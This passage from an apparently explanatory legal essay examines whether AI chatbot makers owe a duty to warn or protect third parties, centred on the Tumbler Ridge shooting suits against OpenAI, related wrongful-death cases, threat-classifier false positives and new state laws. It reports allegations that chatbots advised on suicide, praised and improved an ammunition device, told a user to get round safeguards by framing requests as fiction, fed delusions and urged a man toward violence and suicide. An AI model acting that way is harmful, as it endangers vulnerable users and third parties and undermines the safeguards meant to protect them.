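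Lior would consider extending the duty to self-harm, perhaps by having adult users name an emergency contact in advance. Because the user chooses the contact, this largely avoids the problem of forced disclosure that troubled the judges in *Bellah*. The police are a worse choice. Cheon and colleagues recommend against sending them self-harm cases, and cite research in which people hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared coercive intervention.

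Suicide doesn't fit *Tarasoff* well, because the person in danger is the company's own user. A more natural claim is that the company failed to use ordinary care toward that user, as in the malpractice claim against Bellah's psychiatrist. *Nally* is an obstacle to that claim, but it concerned free counselling by a church.

Liability could also do harm. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* cites a study by Stanford academics in which users of the companion chatbot Replika reported that it had helped them avoid suicide. Such reports cannot establish what the users would have done without it. Still, a company that fears lawsuits might make its chatbot end the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide, and some people would then have nobody to talk to.

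### When the chatbot makes the danger worse

Several families allege more than a failure to act. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT advised their 16-year-old son on methods of suicide and offered to help draft his note, and another suit alleges that it encouraged a man to kill his mother and himself, as Ayanian recounts. If a court accepted these allegations, it could treat the case as misfeasance, which creates an ordinary duty of care even without a special relationship.

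*Dyroff* states that rule, and the operator avoided it because its tools were neutral. A chatbot's maker would find that defence harder to use, since the chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just written. Section 230 offers weaker protection for the same reason, as it does not cover content that a company creates or develops, even in part.

The plaintiff must still prove that the chatbot's words were a substantial factor in causing the death. The obvious way to meet a duty not to encourage violence is to stop the chatbot from encouraging it, which doesn't require warning anyone or reporting to the police. A warning becomes relevant if the chatbot has already helped someone prepare an attack, because that person remains dangerous after the conversation ends. Tobriner's abandoned "bungled attempt" argument from 1974 would fit such a case better than the 1976 opinion does.

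### The arithmetic of false positives

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom will attack someone, and a classifier catches 99% of the attackers but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 other people, so about one in a thousand flagged users would be an attacker.

The company could have people review every flag. Suppose the reviewers clear 99% of the false positives but also mistakenly clear 10% of the attackers. Or the company could raise the classifier's threshold, so that it wrongly flags only 0.001% of harmless users but catches only 60% of the attackers. All these figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

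| Illustrative method | Attackers identified | Others identified | Share correct | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Classifier and human review | 89 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 11 |
| Higher threshold alone | 60 | 1,000 | 1 in 18 | 40 |
| Higher threshold and human review | 54 | 10 | 5 in 6 | 46 |

At ten minutes each, 100,000 reviews would take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for around nine people, so cost is not the main difficulty. The assumption about accuracy is more doubtful, because reviewers see only text, and a future attacker may write much like a novelist or someone venting anger. If the classifier can err in every conversation, rather than once per user, it would also produce far more false positives.

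How much the errors matter depends on what happens after a flag. A brief review takes away some of the user's privacy, but a visit from armed police can do much more harm. Tobriner thought unnecessary warnings were justified by the lives they might save, but he was thinking of therapists with a limited number of patients. Reporting everyone flagged in the table's first row would send police to 100,000 harmless people to find 99 attackers. This is a strong argument against a duty to report every flag, but a much weaker one against a duty to review the most serious flags.

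### Surveillance, silence and the incentive not to look

In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had written to Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. She says she used Claude as a diary, according to a news report that Cheon and colleagues cite. They argue that preventing harm and punishing the writer need separate justifications, and propose that a judge review any use of a reported conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself.

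The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government, does not normally apply to a company that reads its users' chats on its own initiative. But if the law compels the company to search, courts may treat it as an agent of the government. A duty that begins only after the company finds a threat carries less of this risk than a duty to look for threats. Human review can also affect whether the government needs a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images but no Google employee had viewed.

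Users who expect to be reported may stop confiding in chatbots. Cheon and colleagues cite studies which found that, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell and people searched less for terms they thought might attract official attention. Because the studies concern government surveillance, they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be for chatbots. But Clark raised the same problem in 1976, and it would also make the classifiers less effective, since they can flag only what people write.

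If knowledge creates the duty, companies might also monitor less to avoid it. Lior acknowledges this but expects courts to reject wilful blindness. Lior is probably right about a company that ignores specific alerts, but the outcome is less clear for one that never sets up alerts, because a court could hold it liable only by imposing a duty to monitor, with the surveillance that involves.

Congress has already chosen between these options for child sexual abuse material. Platforms must report apparent material to a national clearinghouse once they have actual knowledge of it, but the statute does not require them to monitor users or search for it. Many large platforms search anyway, so a duty to report does not necessarily end voluntary monitoring. A similar rule for threats would be harder to apply. Software can match an image against a list of known ones, and possessing the image is itself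 a crime, whereas judging a threat in a chat means predicting what someone will do. Even with abuse material, a 2024 Stanford study that Cheon and colleagues cite found problems with the quality of reports, and more reports than law enforcement could handle.

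## What have courts, companies and lawmakers done so far?

### The account OpenAI banned

The account that OpenAI suspended in June 2025 belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, then 17, of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an education assistant before shooting herself. The attack injured another 25 people.

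OpenAI has acknowledged that before the shooting it flagged the account for discussion of violence against other people, considered referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and decided the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. It banned the account instead, as Newsday (2026) reported. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

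The two sides disagree about what happened inside the company between the flag and the ban. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", that its investigations team judged the threat credible and recommended telling the RCMP, and that management overruled the team. Complaints filed in September add that the decision came from Chris Lehane, whose department handles public relations, or from someone under him, and that Altman ratified it. Jason Kwon, the executive the investigators report to, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the referral decision and denied that public relations played any role (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

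Kwon's statement, as Bond reports it, covers who decided and why, but does not directly address whether the investigators recommended calling the police. That may be the most important fact in the litigation, because in cases about therapists, California courts ask whether the therapist actually believed the patient was dangerous. If trained reviewers believed the user was dangerous and said so, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it had only a classifier's score.

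### What the plaintiffs claim

The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar critically injured, filed the first lawsuit in British Columbia's Supreme Court on 9 March, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 29 April, victims' families filed seven suits in the federal court in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. That made 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

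The claim closest to *Tarasoff* is that OpenAI knew of the danger and negligently failed to tell the police. The plaintiffs also allege misfeasance. The Gebala complaint accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting and of designing GPT-4o, the model Van Rootselaar used, to reinforce violent thoughts instead of challenging them, according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Mother Jones magazine has since published what it describes as parts of the chats. In one, ChatGPT reportedly called a 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and later suggested how to make it work better. In another, it reportedly advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fiction.

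The Gebala family wants a court order as well as damages. The order would require OpenAI to keep out users whose accounts it has closed for violent misuse, and to alert the police whenever its systems identify a "real-world risk of violence". This reporting requirement is much broader than the duty Lior proposes, which begins only after people have reviewed a case. Read literally, it would require OpenAI to report users to the police based on a classifier's output alone, including its false positives.

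British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. The province says in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It also alleges that OpenAI told the public its safeguards protected minors and everyone else, when those safeguards were inadequate and unenforced.

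Causation is the weak point in the claim that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting. The plaintiffs must show what the RCMP would probably have done with a report of alarming chats in June 2025, and that this would have prevented a shooting eight months later. In Tarasoff, the campus police had a psychologist's letter about Poddar, but they questioned him and let him go. The claim that ChatGPT helped with the preparations avoids part of this difficulty, because it concerns OpenAI's own product and doesn't depend on how the police would have responded.

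The plaintiffs may also have trouble with the identifiable-victim rule. Press accounts of the complaints refer to a threat against "real people" but name no person or school. If the June chats described gun violence in general terms, *Thompson* favours OpenAI. However, that case was about warning a whole neighbourhood, and the plaintiffs here say one call to the police would have been enough.

### OpenAI's defence

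In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss, the federal courts' counterpart to the demurrer in *Tarasoff*. The argument that drew most attention was that British Columbia's courts should hear the cases because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) adds that much of the evidence about causation is in Canada, where a California court can't compel witnesses to testify. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that the province's interest in understanding the shooting "far outweighs" California's interest in regulating companies based there.

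The argument about witnesses is serious, but the argument about the province's interests became harder to make three days after that report, when the province chose to sue in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, explained that OpenAI's decision not to report was made in the United States. The choice of court also affects the duty question, because *Tarasoff* does not bind a court in British Columbia. Even if the cases stay in San Francisco, the judge may have to decide whether California's law or British Columbia's governs the duty.

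OpenAI also denies that it had a duty to warn. A less redacted version of its motion became public in early December. 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a second-hand account in Chinese, describes the motion's argument that no law required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar's conversations to the police, and that a chatbot developer does not owe the special duty that a psychotherapist owes when a patient clearly threatens a specific target.

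According to the same account, OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the chats selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs allege that an update in autumn 2025 made violent material easier for her to obtain. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version and said she would switch to other AI tools. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

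The fall in use helps OpenAI on causation, since it suggests that ChatGPT played a smaller part in the months just before the attack. The refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, which is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT was built to encourage violence. But 1,800 refusals to one teenager also created a long record of what she was asking for, and the plaintiffs can argue that this record should have reached a human reviewer a second time.

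### The order to unseal the chats

On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs quoted in the lawsuits. She found that OpenAI and Altman, who wanted the logs sealed, had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual right to see court records. She called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already reported many of the conversations, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She set the release for 8 December but held back the passages on making explosives and other weapons. She gave the two sides 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing those passages.

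The order is about secrecy, and Corley did not decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. She described ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems as a central issue in the cases, which shows that the litigation is about more than the missing phone call. But she made no finding about those responses.

One of her reasons could matter in other cases. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, which limits who a provider can share its users' messages with. Corley held that the company had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT, but she left open the possibility that it does. If courts later decide that it doesn't, AI companies will lose one reason for not contacting an intended victim directly.

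### Florida State University and the Miami airport

A woman suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first claim is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff reviewed the account and banned it. If a duty to warn began only when a person reviewed an account, it might therefore cover Tumbler Ridge but not Florida State.

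OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment right to free speech. The widow of a man killed in the shooting told a federal court that this right does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Free speech is a stronger defence to the claim that ChatGPT's answers encouraged the gunman than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because calling the police would not restrict what ChatGPT tells its users.

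Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and did not tell users it could be dangerous. This is a product failure-to-warn claim, not a *Tarasoff* claim. The state's attorney general is separately criminally investigating OpenAI over the university shooting.

The suit against Google over Jonathan Gavalas involves both violence and suicide. His father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini persuaded Gavalas, who was 36, that it was conscious and in love with him, and then sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport that would leave no witnesses, according to O'Brien (2026). ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* reports that after this plan failed, the chatbot allegedly urged Gavalas to kill himself, and he died on 2 October 2025. Google's systems allegedly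 flagged his account 38 times without the company restricting it. Google says that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

If the complaint is accurate, travellers near the airport were in danger for a time, and *Tarasoff* might have been relevant to them. But only Gavalas, the user, died, and his father is suing for faulty design, negligence and wrongful death. The case will therefore test what Google owed Gavalas. The 38 alleged flags are still important evidence, though their weight depends on what triggered them and whether any employee saw them.

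### Rulings in the other cases

The ruling that comes closest to recognising a duty of care concerns Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of a mother's suit over her teenage son's suicide go ahead, including the wrongful death claim (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). The mother's lawyers said the ruling addressed the question of a defective product whose foreseeable harms the defendants had a duty to prevent (Tech Justice Law Project, *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!*, 2025). This is the winning side's interpretation, and at this stage the judge had to assume that the alleged facts were true. Any such duty would also be owed to the user. The parties were in settlement talks by April 2026.

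Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, brings together 12 state-court suits in San Francisco. They include the suit by Adam Raine's parents and one by the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of the suits from the motion that led to the order. Five of these are wrongful death claims, for people aged 16 to 48. In four, the plaintiffs allege negligence per se, meaning that the defendant was careless because it broke a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm. The order is procedural and does not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to Raine, Adams or anyone else.

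Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions and told him his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because of the state suit over Adams's death. He refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal claims, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.

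Seeborg's ruling was about parallel lawsuits, but he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and that the risk of a user harming others may differ from the risk of self-harm, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. So if OpenAI knew that its product could lead some users to suicide, that would not show it knew they might kill their relatives. Whether it owed a duty to either Soelberg or his mother remains open.

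A stalking case has produced the most direct protection for a third party so far. In April 2026 an anonymous woman asked a San Francisco court for an emergency order against OpenAI. She said she was in immediate danger from a former boyfriend who had just left a mental health facility and would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. OpenAI said it had suspended his account on 8 April, the day before she sued. In her application, *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she reports that the company's lawyers offered the suspension only "pending a full review". Judge Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give the woman's lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

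An emergency order does not establish liability, and this one mostly required OpenAI to keep in place a step it had already taken. But the case illustrates why the court in 1976 described a duty to protect. The woman already knew she was in danger, so a warning would have added little. She wanted OpenAI to keep the man off ChatGPT and show her what he had written.

The number of suits against AI companies is growing. Bond counted over 30 before September's Tumbler Ridge filings. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a later complaint alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband. If that is true, the husband was as identifiable a victim as Tatiana Tarasoff. Edelson PC (2026), the firm that represents the Raine family and many of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, wrote in May that courts were still working through the threshold legal questions.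 No later ruling described here has settled whether an AI company must protect a stranger from its user.

### When companies call the police

OpenAI had a reporting policy before the shooting. In an August 2025 blog post, two months after it banned Van Rootselaar, the company said that human reviewers examined conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company "may" refer the case to the police. In April 2026, just before the families sued, it stated the rule more firmly, saying that it notifies the police when a conversation shows an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, as Bond reported. It also said it had improved how it assesses and escalates threats and how it detects people who return after a ban.

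The new wording sounds like a commitment, whereas the old wording left the company a choice. But both versions require the danger to be imminent, and that requirement might have excluded Van Rootselaar's account even if everyone at OpenAI had taken her seriously, because the attack was eight months away. Cheon and colleagues propose an exception for concrete preparations, which would handle such a case better. Detecting banned users who return may matter just as much. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar without reporting her, which left her free to continue under another account, and OpenAI says it did not know she was there.

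Such conversations are hard to judge. Prosecutors say that before two University of South Florida doctoral students disappeared, the suspect in their deaths asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body, but crime writers ask the same question. Kwon says that OpenAI consults experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement on its policies, but the company sets and applies the threshold itself.

OpenAI treats suicide differently. In the August 2025 post it said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and that it was exploring a way for users to name a trusted emergency contact. The following month Altman said that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the user's parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities when harm was imminent. OpenAI's approach to adults is close to the court's ruling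 in *Bellah*, but its policy for minors includes a step that no court has imposed on it.

Anthropic also contacts the police about some threats to others, as it did in September 2026 over the Florida woman who wrote to Claude about attacking a sheriff's office. Her case was easier to classify than one without an identifiable victim because she named a target. For suicide risk, Anthropic said in December 2025 that a classifier checks conversations for signs of crisis and triggers a banner listing sources of human help. Both companies therefore contact the police about some threats to others but direct most users who are a danger to themselves to crisis services.

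### Statutes and bills

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots that deal mainly with the user's own safety. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it bars an operator from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must publish the protocol on its website and, from July 2027, tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals it made, without identifying anyone.

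The law has extra rules for users the operator knows to be minors, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. A family could sue on this basis after a suicide. The victim of a shooting would have much more trouble suing, because the required protocol concerns suicide and self-harm and does not require the operator to notify the police or a threatened person.

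New York's law, in force since November 2025, has a similar scope. An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The required information again goes to the user, and the law creates no duty to warn a third party.

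Both laws cover chatbots that can sustain something like a personal relationship, and exclude tools used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant like ChatGPT could be covered or excluded, depending on how a court reads the definitions and how people use the product.

Canada's government introduced a bill in June 2026 that would hold chatbot providers liable for harms, according to *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide* (McLauchlan, 2026). Such liability could cover both users and third parties. Unlike a reporting law, it makes a company pay after someone is hurt and leaves the company to judge beforehand which threats to report.

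Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants companies to be required to report violent threats, because the people who currently review safety systems also profit from them. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, doubts that lawsuits and regulation would prevent such attacks. He told NPR that it is often unclear what causes someone to commit an atrocity, and that strict rules could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them most. A reporting law would at least stop companies from choosing their own threshold for reporting. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether the law should cover a threat like Van Rootselaar's, made eight months before the attack.
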